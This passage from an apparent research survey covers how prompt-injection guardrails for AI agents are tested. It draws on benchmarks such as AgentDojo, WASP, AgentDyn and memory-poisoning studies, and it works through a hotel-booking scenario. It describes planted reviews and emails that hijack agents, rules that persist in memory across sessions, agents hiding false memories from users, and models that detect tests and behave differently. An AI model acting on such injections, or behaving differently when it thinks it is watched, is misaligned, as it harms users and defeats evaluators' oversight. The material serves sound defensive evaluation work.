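Suppose the agent in an attacked run saves the wrong hotel. The planted review may have distracted it, the guardrail may have removed the page with the right hotel, or the agent may be bad at comparing hotels. To separate these explanations, the tester needs a clean twin, which is the same run with the planted part of the review replaced by ordinary text of about the same length. Running the twin with and without the guardrail shows how much the guardrail impairs the agent when there is no attack.

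The clean twin of an attacked scenario has to use the same task. Evtimov and colleagues report that one GPT-4o agent completed 82% of users' tasks under attack and 19% of tasks on clean pages. The agent scored higher under attack because those runs used very simple tasks, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue, while the clean tasks came from WebArena, an older test of web agents with long and difficult tasks. The two figures therefore can't show how much the attack reduced the agent's utility. Debenedetti and colleagues avoid this problem by also running every user task without an attack.

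A guardrail that does well on clean twins might still block anything that resembles an instruction. A hard negative tests for this with harmless content that looks like one. In the hotel scenario, the review could tell guests to ignore the directions on the map and use the north entrance. This is worded like many attacks but is only advice, so the correct outcome is the same as for the clean twin.

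A more demanding hard negative contains an instruction that the agent has to follow. The booking site might display a notice telling visitors to select "flexible rate" to see the cancellation terms. If a guardrail removes the notice, the agent can't find out which hotels offer free cancellation.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, put at least one helpful instruction of this second sort in the path of each of their 60 user tasks. Typical examples are a bank's request for a one-time password or a link that accepts an invitation. Their results for a GPT-4o agent with three released detectors show why this matters:

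| Detector | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

ProtectAI has the best result in the last column, but it leaves the agent unable to do anything. PromptGuard 2 does no visible harm without an attack (the difference between 53.3% and 60.0% is four tasks, which could easily be noise), but under attack it reduces the number of tasks the agent completes by more than half. Li and colleagues explain that when PromptGuard 2 raises a flag, the deployment discards the whole tool output, which often contains information the agent needs.

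AgentDyn attributes the losses with ProtectAI and PIGuard to the detectors' inability to tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. That is probably part of the explanation, but every AgentDyn task contains a helpful instruction, so there is no version without one for comparison. ProtectAI may also be flagging ordinary emails and pages, as it did in Biswas's tests. A test could separate the two causes by including both a clean version with no embedded instructions and a hard negative, which is a clean version with a helpful instruction.

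Hard negatives also need a defensible label. In one of AgentDyn's supposedly helpful messages, a friend recommends a website that offers discount coupons in exchange for the email address of the user's shopping account. In another, a friend sends her username and password and asks the user to buy her a light bulb. A guardrail might reasonably stop the agent in both cases, but the benchmark would record a failure if the task depended on the message. The label is easier to defend when the user has approved the source. For example, one AgentDyn request tells the agent to follow the instructions in an email from John.

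Chennabasappa and colleagues built a benchmark of 300 benign and 300 malicious scenarios. They began with harmless tasks in a simulation of smartphone apps such as a calendar, a messaging service and email, and then planted injections in the tools' outputs. The malicious scenarios cover seven injection techniques and eight categories of threat. On Meta's in-house tests for hijacked goals, AlignmentCheck caught over 80% of the attacks with a false-positive rate below 4%. That false-positive rate is less reassuring if few tool outputs in the benign scenarios contain anything like an instruction, because a guardrail could then achieve a low rate and still block the booking site's notice about flexible rates.

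### What the attacker can reach

Tests can exaggerate the danger by giving the attacker too much control. Evtimov and colleagues point out that someone who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page can collect credit card numbers without hijacking an agent. In WASP, the attacker is an ordinary user of a GitLab or Reddit clone who can open an issue, write a post or leave a comment. The attacker can't create pop-ups, change the layout, edit what others wrote or access the agent's internals.

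Li and colleagues criticise AgentDojo on similar grounds. One of its tasks sends the agent to the personal website of a woman called Dora to find her email address, and the injection appears in the main text of her page. But Dora is supposed to be harmless, and a defence can't tell whether she or an intruder wrote the text. AgentDyn places web-page injections in an advertising banner instead, because websites sell that space to strangers. Strangers can also write guest reviews, like the one in the hotel scenario. In his account of Chrome's defences, Parker lists user reviews among the places where injections can appear.

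How much the attacker knows is a separate choice from how much access they have. By default, the injections in WASP mention what the user asked for, which a stranger posting a comment would seldom know. When Evtimov and colleagues removed this information, the share of runs in which the attack at least diverted the agent fell from 23% to 7% for GPT-4o and from 50% to 32% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both agents had a system prompt that warned them about injections. Debenedetti and colleagues found only marginal gains from telling the attacker more about the system or the user. These results are compatible, since knowing the user's request probably helps an attacker more than knowing the user's name. The hotel scenario falls in between, because the attacker can guess that readers of the page are looking for a hotel but knows nothing about Marta.

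DoomArena makes these choices configurable through three entries: the component the attacker controls, the attack to use on it, and a success filter that checks whether the attack worked. A wrapper around the environment, called an attack gateway, inserts the malicious content into the state before the agent receives its next observation. The agent and the original tasks do not change. In the hotel scenario, the component would be the review text and the success filter would be the check on the sent folder. To try an advertising banner instead, a tester could change only the component, if the gateway supports banners.

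This flexibility makes it easy to change several things at once. Boisvert and colleagues give the example of an agent against which attacks succeed 2.7% of the time when the user is malicious and 39.1% of the time when a product catalogue is. According to their results table, however, the first figure comes from airline tasks and the second from retail tasks, and the attack and its goal also differ. The comparison shows that results vary a lot between scenarios, but not how much of the difference comes from the attacker's position.

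### How the designs compare

| Design | Size | Environment | What it holds fixed or varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 97 user tasks, 27 attacker goals, 629 attacked cases | Simulated office, Slack, travel and banking applications | Runs every user task with and without attacks |
| WASP | 4 user tasks, 21 attacker goals, 84 attacked cases | Working clones of GitLab and Reddit | Limits the attacker to what a user of the site can post |
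| DoomArena | Borrows tasks, such as 114 on a Reddit clone | Existing test environments for web and tool-using agents | Sets the attacked component, the attack and the success rule separately |
| AgentDyn | 60 user tasks, 28 attacker goals, 560 attacked cases | Simulated shopping, GitHub and everyday applications | Puts a helpful instruction in the path of every task |
| LlamaFirewall's benchmark | 300 benign and 300 malicious scenarios | Simulated smartphone applications | Balances the two halves and varies technique and threat |

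Most attacked cases are made by combining user tasks with attacker goals. AgentDojo pairs every user task in an application area with every attacker goal in that area, which gives 40 × 6 cases for office work, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking, or 629 in total. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* gives over 900 combinations for AgentDojo, presumably because the benchmark has grown. WASP pairs each of its 21 goals with two user tasks and two ways of presenting the injection.

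Only WASP and DoomArena put the agent in a browser on working websites. AgentDojo's agent calls a tool that returns a page as plain text, and it never clicks on anything. Its tools read and change data stored as objects in a program, with no website behind them. AgentDyn keeps the tool calls but makes the pages more realistic by using HTML instead of plain text. Its sites also respond to the agent. For example, when an agent fills in a form to request an invoice, an email with the invoice arrives in the inbox.

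Another difference is how much of the task an agent can plan before it reads anything. In AgentDojo, paying a particular bill takes two calls, one to read the file and one to send the money, and the agent can predict both from the request. Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan along the way, so a defence that makes the agent stick to its first plan loses little on that benchmark. CaMeL, which strictly enforces the first plan, completed no tasks on AgentDyn.

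*AutoDojo* (2026) sorts AgentDyn's 60 user tasks by what the request leaves open. In 12, the agent must work out which actions to take; in 30, it must find some of the details; and 18 are fully specified. These differences suggest that the tasks vary in how much they test plan-based defences. They are consistent with Li and colleagues' claim that every task requires replanning, since even a fully specified payment may trigger a request for a one-time password. *AutoDojo* leaves CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would need extensive policies written for each application area, so a lack of suitable policies may have contributed to CaMeL's score of zero. The hotel scenario belongs with the 30 tasks that leave details open, because the request names the actions and the recipient, but the agent must find the hotel and the price on the site.

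AgentDyn's tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps against 3.5 for AgentDojo, with 33 tools instead of 20. An undefended GPT-4o agent under attack completed all the two-step tasks but only 23.6% of those with more than ten steps, and attacks succeeded most often on tasks of around six steps. A benchmark with short tasks will therefore tend to overstate an agent's usefulness on long ones.

Small decisions in the set-up can also matter. The agents that Li and colleagues tested often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which lowered their scores, so the researchers added an instruction to complete every task without asking. This makes the runs comparable but removes a protection that real products, such as Chrome's agent, rely on. Boisvert and colleagues end the run and count the task as failed when a guardrail raises an alarm. With a GPT-4o judge as the guardrail, the success rate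 of banner attacks on a GPT-4o agent in the Reddit clone fell from 81% to zero, and the rate of tasks completed under attack fell from 11% to zero. A guardrail that removed the banner and let the agent continue might have saved some of those tasks.

### An isolated copy of the web

These tests can't be run on live websites because the agent might send real emails or buy things. Sites also change between runs, so two guardrails would be tested on different pages. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, a post about testing Chrome's auto browse agent, describes an artificial web of thousands of simulated sites that Google built for this purpose.

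The agent can still go to a real address, such as YouTube's. It uses a copy of Chrome that runs without a visible window in an isolated sandbox. The sandbox intercepts the request before it reaches the internet and passes it to a local proxy, a program that answers in place of the real server and returns a generated site. Chrome would normally refuse such a page, because it checks security certificates to guard against impostors between the browser and a site. So the proxy creates a certificate for each address and signs it with an authority that Google has set the sandboxed browser to trust. An outside attacker couldn't do this on a user's computer without administrator rights.

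Every run starts from the same baseline, so in the hotel scenario the tester would have to reset the listings, the reviews, the sent folder and the memory store between runs. The memory store is the easiest to overlook. If an attacked run leaves a false note there and a clean twin runs next, the note contaminates the twin. A tester who wants to study such notes has to carry them over deliberately.

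Google uses AI agents to build the sites. A person describes what a user should be able to do, a research agent turns this into a specification, a builder agent writes the code, and critic agents click through the result and report faults. A specification for a shop might include a basket that keeps its contents and a checkout with several steps. This process produces far more sites than anyone could build by hand. WASP instead fills its two clones with pages scraped from the original sites, so its content is less varied but written by people. Generated pages may well be tidier than real ones, in which case a guardrail that is confused by clutter could do better on them than on real sites.

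The generated sites have to be convincing because a model that suspects a test may behave differently. Google found that agents often noticed when a site felt static or unfinished. It also rejected the simple option of hosting all the sites under one test domain, because models could recognize the test from the address. Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026) reports that the engineers originally selected the attack through a parameter in the page's address, but models often noticed the odd parameter and concluded that they were being tested. The engineers now put an identifier for the attack in a request header, and the server inserts the malicious content into the page, so the address looks normal.

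Such suspicion could bias the results in either direction. A model that recognises a security test might be more careful than usual, which would lower the attack success rate, or less careful because it assumes nothing real is at stake. Mediasat reports that a hacking group called Aur0ra exploited the second tendency by repeatedly telling a coding agent that its malicious operations were a simulation. A telltale address could also distort a guardrail's score. A guardrail that reads addresses could learn to recognise the parameter and catch every attack from that alone, much as Fomin's classifiers recognised datasets.

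Familiar names also make a scenario more realistic. AgentDojo uses only invented people and organisations. Li and colleagues kept some real identifiers, such as GitHub's official sender address, because a model may have learned in training that a message from this address deserves more trust than one from a private account. Google's redirected addresses have the same advantage. If the hotel scenario used a made-up booking site, the agent and the guardrail couldn't apply anything they had learned about real ones.

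Because Google controls the server, it can also place an injection in text, in an image or in the labels that a page provides for assistive software, at any step of a task. Mediasat reports that the system produces more than 1,000 attack variants a day per engineer, compared with a few dozen by hand. Variants of one attack may resemble each other closely, though, so the number is a better measure of the system's speed than of the range of attacks it covers.

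### State checks and model judges

Each run has to be scored once it ends. The main argument for scoring with code is that an injection can't manipulate it. Debenedetti and colleagues rejected model judges for AgentDojo because an attack that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. A judge that reads the agent's record will often read the planted text too. Code also gives the same result every time on the same record, which helps when two guardrails differ by only a few runs.

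But a code check catches only what its author anticipated. If the hotel agent leaked the trip details through a web address instead of an email, the check on the sent folder would report that the attack had failed. Comparing the state before and after can also miss what happened in between, such as a message the agent sent and then deleted. A record of tool calls helps with both problems. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses AgentDojo to test 13 models and judges attacks by the tool calls as well as the final state.

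Partial hijacking is harder to check with code. Evtimov and colleagues use a rule on the final state to decide whether the attacker's goal was achieved, and a GPT-4o judge to decide whether the attack at least diverted the agent from the user's task. The judge is given some worked examples and reads the agent's reasoning and actions. An agent based on OpenAI's o1 was diverted in 86% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in only 17%. For a GPT-4o agent that read screenshots along with the page outline, the figures were 43% and 4%.

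Judged by the final state alone, the GPT-4o agent would have looked nearly safe. Evtimov and colleagues reviewed a set of its runs by hand and found that it often took a first step for the attacker, then got confused or returned to the user's task. They call this "security through incompetence". The agents they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and a more capable one would probably finish more of the attacker's tasks it starts. The partial score therefore gives a better warning of what might happen when a developer upgrades the model.

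That score depends on the judge's accuracy. In the runs labelled by hand, the agent's first action served the attacker nearly half the time, which is close to the judge's 43% and offers some support for it. But those runs covered a single user task, and similar totals don't show that the judge was right about each run. Comparing the judge's verdicts with a person's on the same runs would be a stronger test.

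A judge is riskier still when the guardrail is also a prompted model. Boisvert and colleagues used GPT-4o as a guardrail in some of their tests. If the same model also scored the runs, it could easily miss an injection it had already missed as a guardrail, and the run would count as safe. Their success filters avoid this by checking for a concrete event, such as the agent issuing a refund.

Evaluators can answer some questions about a failed attack from the log of attempted calls, without a judge. If no message reached the attacker's address, the log shows whether the hotel agent ignored the review or wrote the email and had it blocked. The log would still miss an agent that planned to send the details but dropped the plan before calling the tool. To detect that, a judge or a person would have to read the agent's reasoning.

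## Scenarios in which memory carries an injection into a later session

The hotel scenario ends once the agent has saved its choice and emailed Marta. Suppose the planted review doesn't affect that email but gets the agent to save a note saying that trip details should always go to a second address as well. The attack check is based on the sent folder, so it records the attack as failed. A person going through the unexplained changes might spot the note, but the test can't show whether it affects later sessions, because the tester resets the memory store before the next run. In real use nobody resets it, so the note can still influence the agent a week later, after the review is gone.

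In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) compare injections that persist in memory to cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a victim's browser run an attacker's code as if it came from a trusted website. In the reflected form, the code travels in the request, typically inside a link, and the site copies it into the page it returns, so it runs for that visit only. In the stored form, the attacker saves the code on the site, for instance in a comment, and it runs for everyone who later loads the page. An ordinary indirect injection resembles the reflected form because it works during the task in which the agent retrieves it, while one that reaches the agent's memory resembles the stored form because it can affect every session that loads the memory.

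A browser runs stored code whenever the page loads, but an agent must retrieve the note and then follow it, and either step can fail.

The later task may be unrelated to the earlier one. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes an attack in which a user gives the agent a document and asks a question about it. Later, the user asks for a new calendar event, and a rule saved from the document makes the agent add the attacker's account as an attendee.

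### The chain from exposure to effect

A cross-session test has five things to measure:

- **Exposure:** the agent reads the content that carries the injection.
- **Retention:** after the first session, memory holds the attacker's rule or claim, in whatever wording.
- **Recall:** the memory system puts that entry into the context of a later session. Some memory files load every time, while other entries appear only if a search selects them.
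- **Effect:** the later task turns out as the attacker wanted.
- **Disclosure:** the agent tells the user about the note, either when it saves the note or when it uses it.

The first four multiply:

*P(attack works) = P(exposed) × P(retained | exposed) × P(recalled | retained) × P(effect | recalled)*

With invented figures for 1,000 two-session runs:

| Stage | Runs that reach it | Share of the previous stage |
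|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the planted review | 900 | 90% |
| Memory keeps the note | 720 | 80% |
| The second session recalls it | 180 | 25% |
| The agent acts on it | 72 | 40% |

The attack works in 7.2% of runs, but 72% of the memory stores now contain the attacker's note. The final rate could rise without any further effort from the attacker. If the next task were closer to the subject of the note, and a new model followed its memory more faithfully, recall might be 80% and effect 60%, and the attack would work in 35% of runs. More sessions also give the note more chances. At the original rates, each later session has a one-in-ten chance of triggering a retained note, so after ten sessions the attack would have worked in about 47% of runs. (This assumes independent sessions. An agent that ignores a note once will probably tend to ignore it again.)

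Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, measured a real chain of this kind. Their 486 cases cover shopping, travel and finance. In each one, the agent receives the attacker's content, the session ends, and a new session starts with an innocent request and no conversation history. These are their results for three of the five models on the travel cases:

| Model | Written to storage | Recalled, if written | Acted on, if recalled | End to end |
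|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.0% | 69.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.8% | 95.8% | 88.7% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 97.5% | 55.9% | 53.1% |

Llama looks by far the safest in the last column, although it stored the attacker's content far more often than GLM did. A user might run Llama for a while and then switch to GLM with the same storage. If GLM treated Llama's notes like its own, the end-to-end rate would be 0.850 × 0.958 × 0.887, or 72%, which is worse than for either model alone.

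### Where four benchmarks enter the chain

Gadgil and colleagues started with the payload already in a fictional user's memory files and did not examine how it got there. They tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with two models each. The payloads were rules to expose a private key, install a software version with known security holes, or recommend a particular credit card. Each sequence had a task where the rule could apply, an unrelated task, and another task where the rule could apply. They ran ten trials per condition.

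*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents across two sessions. In the first, the agent meets the attacker's rule in a message or document while carrying out a request to adopt a workflow convention. If a model judge finds the complete rule in memory, a second session gives the agent an ordinary task that doesn't mention the rule, without the original message or document. In one example, an imported note changes who should receive a reimbursement, and a later expense summary names the wrong payee. Each of the 288 cases ran three times with GPT-5 and three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash on both Claude Code and the open-source assistant OpenClaw, for a total of 3,456 episodes.

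*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) presents WhisperBench, a benchmark of 108 cases that delivers the attack through a working mail server. One malicious email sits among ordinary ones, and the agent reads the inbox either when the user asks or on a schedule in the background. The benchmark scores the attack on memory injection, stealth, and effect on a later session.

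Only *MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses agents built for the web. The agents store images and text in memory, and the experimenters insert the malicious entries directly. The entries are meant to stay dormant until a page shows a particular visual mark. The tests cover three agent frameworks, four models and four kinds of malicious goal.

| Benchmark | Exposure | Retention | Recall | Effect | Disclosure |
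|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Memory | Skipped | Whether a planted rule survives | Not separate | Yes | Individual cases |
| MemHarmBench | Message or document | Yes | Not separate | Yes | No |
| WhisperBench | Email | Yes | Not separate | Yes | Yes |
| MemVenom | Skipped | Skipped | Yes | Yes | No |

### Getting into memory

How readily an agent saves an injected rule depends heavily on the set-up. In early attempts, Gadgil and colleagues could not readily get outside content to rewrite an agent's memory files. In WhisperBench, five hand-written attacks never planted a false memory in an agent running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attack generator trained against a simulated agent succeeded in 96% of background runs with GPT-5.4 and 73% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 56 cases kept out of its training. A retention rate of zero against familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety.

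Retention was also high in MemHarmBench. The table shows the indirect attacks, with the first and last columns worked out from the published counts:

| Agent and model | Rule retained | Acted on, if retained | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

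The two middle rows have the same final rate because Claude Code with GPT-5 saves more of the rules, while OpenClaw with Gemini acts on more of those it saves. A guard on memory writes would have more to catch in Claude Code with GPT-5.

These retention rates are probably higher than a web page the agent happens to visit could produce, because the user asks the agent to adopt the convention, and the agent gets one follow-up prompt if the rule doesn't reach memory. In a smaller experiment with different cases and no follow-up, Claude Code retained the rule 50% of the time with GPT-5 and 40% with Gemini. In the main experiment, each configuration retained exactly the same number of indirect rules in all three repetitions. This is surprising for systems that vary from run to run, so the repetitions may add less evidence than three runs normally would.

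In an experiment closer to browsing, Wang and colleagues put the injection in a seller's image on a static shop page and gave the page to Claude Code running Claude Haiku 5.5. The agent retained the rule in 52.5% of cases, compared with 60.0% when the same words appeared as text.

### From memory to action

In MemVenom, once the page showed the visual mark, agents recalled the injected memory more than 90% of the time in 47 of the 48 combinations of framework, model and goal. How often they followed it varied far more. With GPT-5.4 in one framework, the agent followed a recalled memory 29% of the time when the goal was an unauthorised payment and 91% when the goal was deleting data. When the experimenters left out the entry that gets the rest recalled, the end-to-end success rate dropped to zero, although agents still followed a recalled memory 94% of the time. An end-to-end score alone would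 have missed the injected entries that remained in the memory store.

Unrelated sessions between exposure and the final task offer limited protection. Wang and colleagues tested this in the smaller Claude Code experiment. After four such sessions, the rule was still in memory in 43% of GPT-5 cases, down from 50%, and the agent acted on it in 30%, down from 35%. The Gemini figures declined by similar amounts.

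An agent can also refuse a rule and still keep it. The results of Gadgil and colleagues, averaged over the three goals, show the gap:

| Model | Attack succeeds | Rule still in memory at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Opus never exposed the key or recommended the card, but it left both rules in place nearly every time. In one transcript, it identifies the card rule as a likely injection, ignores it, and asks whether the user wants it deleted. Asking is reasonable, since an agent that freely edits its own instructions has other risks, but a weaker model may load the rule before the user answers. GPT-5.2 never ran the installation that the software rule called for, so it scored zero on attack success. However, it moved the instruction into a file that loads at the start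 of every session, which is worse than leaving it in place.

An injection can also reach a later session through project files. With Haiku, exposure of the private key rose from 60% in the first task to 100% in the second. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to harmful code that the first session left in a project file, where it looked like established practice. Ten trials are too few to establish the size of this effect, and a separate batch of first sessions gave 80%. Even so, a tester who wipes only the memory store between runs could leave part of the attack behind.

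### Whether the user finds out

Disclosure is harder to fit into the chain, because it doesn't stop an attack unless the user reads the message and does something about it. WhisperBench counts an end-to-end success only if the agent saves the false memory, gives no sign of it to the user, and later behaves as the attacker intended. The results below are for the trained attack generator:

| Condition | Saved | Hidden from user | Later behaviour affected | All three |
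|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, background check | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4, user asks for a mail check | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4, user also asks what the agent did | 67.9% | 7.1% | 48.2% | 1.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, user asks for a mail check | 98.2% | 21.4% | 85.7% | 21.4% |

Asking the agent to list its actions cuts the rate in the last column from 75.0% to 1.8%, but the agent still saved the false memory in two thirds of cases, and the memory affected later behaviour in almost half. A user who skims the reply is about as exposed as the last two figures suggest. MiniMax's final rate is low for a similar reason. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model tends to include its reasoning in its replies, which reveals the attack without preventing it.

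The effect rates in this table are high partly because the benchmark includes only the 108 of 200 candidate cases in which a false memory, put directly into an agent's store, changed the agent's behaviour. This selection makes it easier to study failures to write a false memory to the store, but a rate for all false memories would have to include the 92 that did not change behaviour.

MemHarmBench instead checks whether the agent's behaviour looks wrong. Averaged over the four configurations, 55.7% of retained indirect rules led to a run in which the agent made the attacker's choice, delivered everything else the user had asked for, and showed no looping or contradictions. A guardrail that detects erratic behaviour would be little help in those runs.

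### The hotel agent, one week later

To extend the hotel scenario, the tester keeps the first session but changes the attacker's goal to saving a lasting note about a second recipient in the agent's memory. The second session starts a week later in the scenario's time, with an empty conversation and the same memory store. The user asks the agent to book an airport transfer and email Marta the full itinerary. The booking site now shows Hotel Almada without the planted review.

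| Stage | Source | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Page log, session 1 | The agent opened the page with the planted review |
| Retention | Memory store after session 1 | An entry tells the agent to send trip details to the second address |
| Recall | Context log, session 2 | The memory system gave the agent that entry |
| Effect | Sent folder, session 2 | A message with trip details went to the second address |
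| Disclosure | Replies to the user, both sessions | The agent mentioned the note or the extra recipient |

The clean twin has to cover both sessions, with an ordinary review in the first. An equally important test is a hard negative in which the user did ask the agent, some weeks earlier, to copy an assistant on every itinerary. That memory entry looks much like the attacker's, and a guardrail that deletes it breaks a feature the user relies on.

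The tester can also save a copy of the poisoned store and start many second sessions from it. Every test of the guardrails on recall and on action would then use the same notes, even if the agent seldom saves a poisoned one in the first session.

### Where a guardrail could act

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts memory defences by whether they act when the agent writes an entry, when it retrieves one, or just before a memory affects a decision. Screening the original page or email comes before all of these.

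A detector could flag the review when the agent reads it in the first session. WhisperBench tested detection at this stage with DataSentinel, which inspected each incoming email and missed 92% of the attacks. A second guardrail, AgentDoG, audited the record of the whole run, including the memory write. It missed 93% on OpenClaw and 40% on Claude Code's development kit. The OpenClaw figures of 92% and 93% are consistent with 98 and 100 misses out of 107, the number of attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.4 in the two modes together, so they probably cover only attacks that the agent itself had failed to resist. Zhang and colleagues give no false-positive rates for either guardrail.

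Dash and colleagues argue that defences belong at the point where the agent writes to memory, because a false entry worded as a plausible policy looks legitimate when it arrives. It can be detected only by comparing it with what the agent has permission to store. The hotel user asked the agent to save its choice of hotel, so a rule about email recipients goes beyond the request. The comparison is much less useful if the agent has a standing instruction to save anything helpful. None of the four benchmarks tested a guardrail that checks individual entries as the agent writes them. AgentDoG came closest, because its audit included the write.

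Even a good check on what gets written to memory would miss some attacks. *MemPoison* (2026) distinguishes entries that are harmful by themselves from those that do harm only in combination or when a later task triggers them. For example, one note might say that Marta's assistant handles all travel, and another might give an address for the assistant. Either note could be true, but together they could lead the agent to send Marta's itinerary to the attacker.

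A guardrail that runs when a memory is recalled has access to both the entry and the current task. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) proposes a model judge that discards retrieved memories if they are irrelevant to the user's query or contain instructions from an untrusted source. The hotel agent's note is relevant to sending an itinerary, so the judge can catch it only if the store still records that it came from a guest review. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defence for multi-agent systems, checks memories at both writing and retrieval. It also relies on accurate records of origin, and forged records may get past it.

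**On action.** In the second session, a guardrail could compare the drafted email with the user's request, which names only Marta. This check wouldn't require tracing the source of the extra address, but without access to the user's real preferences, the guardrail would also block the copy to the assistant.

In MemVenom, Zhang and colleagues tested two safeguards with malicious entries already in memory, so the safeguards could only block recall or action. On one framework, fixed safety rules reduced the end-to-end rate from 94% to 78%, and the moderation model LlamaGuard reduced it to 76%. On another, the rules reduced it from 80% to 76%, and LlamaGuard reduced it to 51%. These end-to-end rates don't show whether a safeguard stopped the agent from recalling the entries or from acting on them.

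Bad Memory and MemHarmBench tested no guardrails, although Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review of changes to the most influential memory files. WhisperBench tested guardrails in the session when the email arrived, and MemVenom tested them in the session when the memory took effect. None of the four tested the same guardrail in both sessions, so they can't show how often a check on recall or action would catch a note that an earlier check had let through.

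## How a guardrail is scored inside a scenario

After each run of the hotel scenario, the tester records whether the agent read an injection, whether the guardrail flagged anything, and whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. A detection score compares the flags with either what the agent read or what it did, and that choice can change a guardrail's true-positive rate by more than 20 percentage points.

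### Present, flagged, carried out

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, built a corpus that keeps these facts apart. It contains 12,536 synthetic trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. They cover email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks, and fall into four categories:

| Category | Trajectories | In the hotel scenario |
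|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4,000 | The agent reads an ordinary review and emails Marta |
| Successful attack | 5,536 | The agent reads the planted review and also emails the attacker |
| Resisted attack | 1,500 | The agent reads the planted review and emails only Marta |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | A guest advises readers to ignore the map, and the agent emails Marta |

Pinjari and Saint-Germain count only successful attacks as positives. They advise reporting the false-positive rate separately for each of the other three categories, because a detector can fail on each for a different reason.

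When an agent resists an attack, whether the guardrail was wrong to flag it depends on the guardrail's job. A detector that screens the review before the agent reads it should flag the injection, because the agent's reaction can't be known yet. A monitor that halts agents once they deviate from the user's task should let this run continue, because the agent is still doing that task.

DriftNet, a small classifier trained on this corpus, shows how much the definition matters. In Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, it competes with a baseline that uses only surface features, such as suspicious keywords and the number of outside recipients. These are the shares of test trajectories that each one flagged:

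| Category | Surface baseline | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 57.9% (449 of 775) | 98.5% (763 of 775) |
| Benign | 9.0% (47 of 525) | 1.5% (8 of 525) |
| Resisted attack | 17.0% (37 of 218) | 0% (0 of 218) |
| Hard negative | 8.3% (17 of 204) | 2.9% (6 of 204) |

The same counts give different rates if the resisted attacks become positives:

| What counts as a positive | Baseline TPR | Baseline FPR | DriftNet TPR | DriftNet FPR |
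|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent carried out an injection | 57.9% | 10.7% | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| An injection was present | 48.9% | 8.8% | 76.8% | 1.9% |

DriftNet's designers trained this verdict to pass resisted attacks, so its lower rate in the second row is intended. Its second output, which labels each step, found all 218 resisted injections. A tester who wants to know whether an injection was present should score that output instead.

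DriftNet would probably do worse on other data. One language model generated the whole corpus, and a simple lookup of each trajectory's fictional user and contacts can separate compromised from uncompromised runs with 86% accuracy. DriftNet also processes the log only after a run has finished, so it can use later steps to classify earlier ones, but it can't block anything.

*StepGuard* makes a similar distinction for a guard model that checks each tool call before it runs. The guard reports separately whether a source of risk is present and whether the proposed action is unsafe. In one example, a user asks an agent to read a tweet, and the tweet tells the agent to block several shopping sites in a company's network settings. The guard correctly lets the agent read the tweet and marks the attempt to change the settings as unsafe. But in 79 of the guard's 307 false positives on static tests,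 the context contained something suspicious that the agent had handled safely.

Even the presence of an injection is hard to define when the attacker plants a false statement instead of an instruction. In *PIArena*, a platform that runs many defences against the same attacks, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) put false statements into passages that a model used to answer factual questions. The attack succeeded 81% of the time both without a defence and with PIGuard. In the hotel scenario, the equivalent would be a review falsely claiming that Hotel Almada no longer offers free cancellation. A detector of planted instructions has little to find in such a review, so the tester should decide beforehand whether missing it counts as an error.

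### False alarms over a whole task

Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags a share *f* of benign items, and an agent reads *n* of them during a task. The guardrail passes any one item with probability 1 − *f*. If its errors are independent, it passes all of them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

*P(blocked) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

At *f* = 1% and *n* = 50, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If every flag ends the task, a detector that correctly passes 99% of harmless pages will stop about two in five harmless 50-page tasks.

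| False-positive rate per item | 5 items | 20 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 92.3% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a cookie notice sets off the detector on every page of one site, the false alarms cluster in tasks that visit that site. A 1% false-alarm rate stops only 1% of tasks if each task has either fifty false alarms or none, but it stops 50% if no task has more than one. Finding where a guardrail falls between these limits requires counting false alarms per task.

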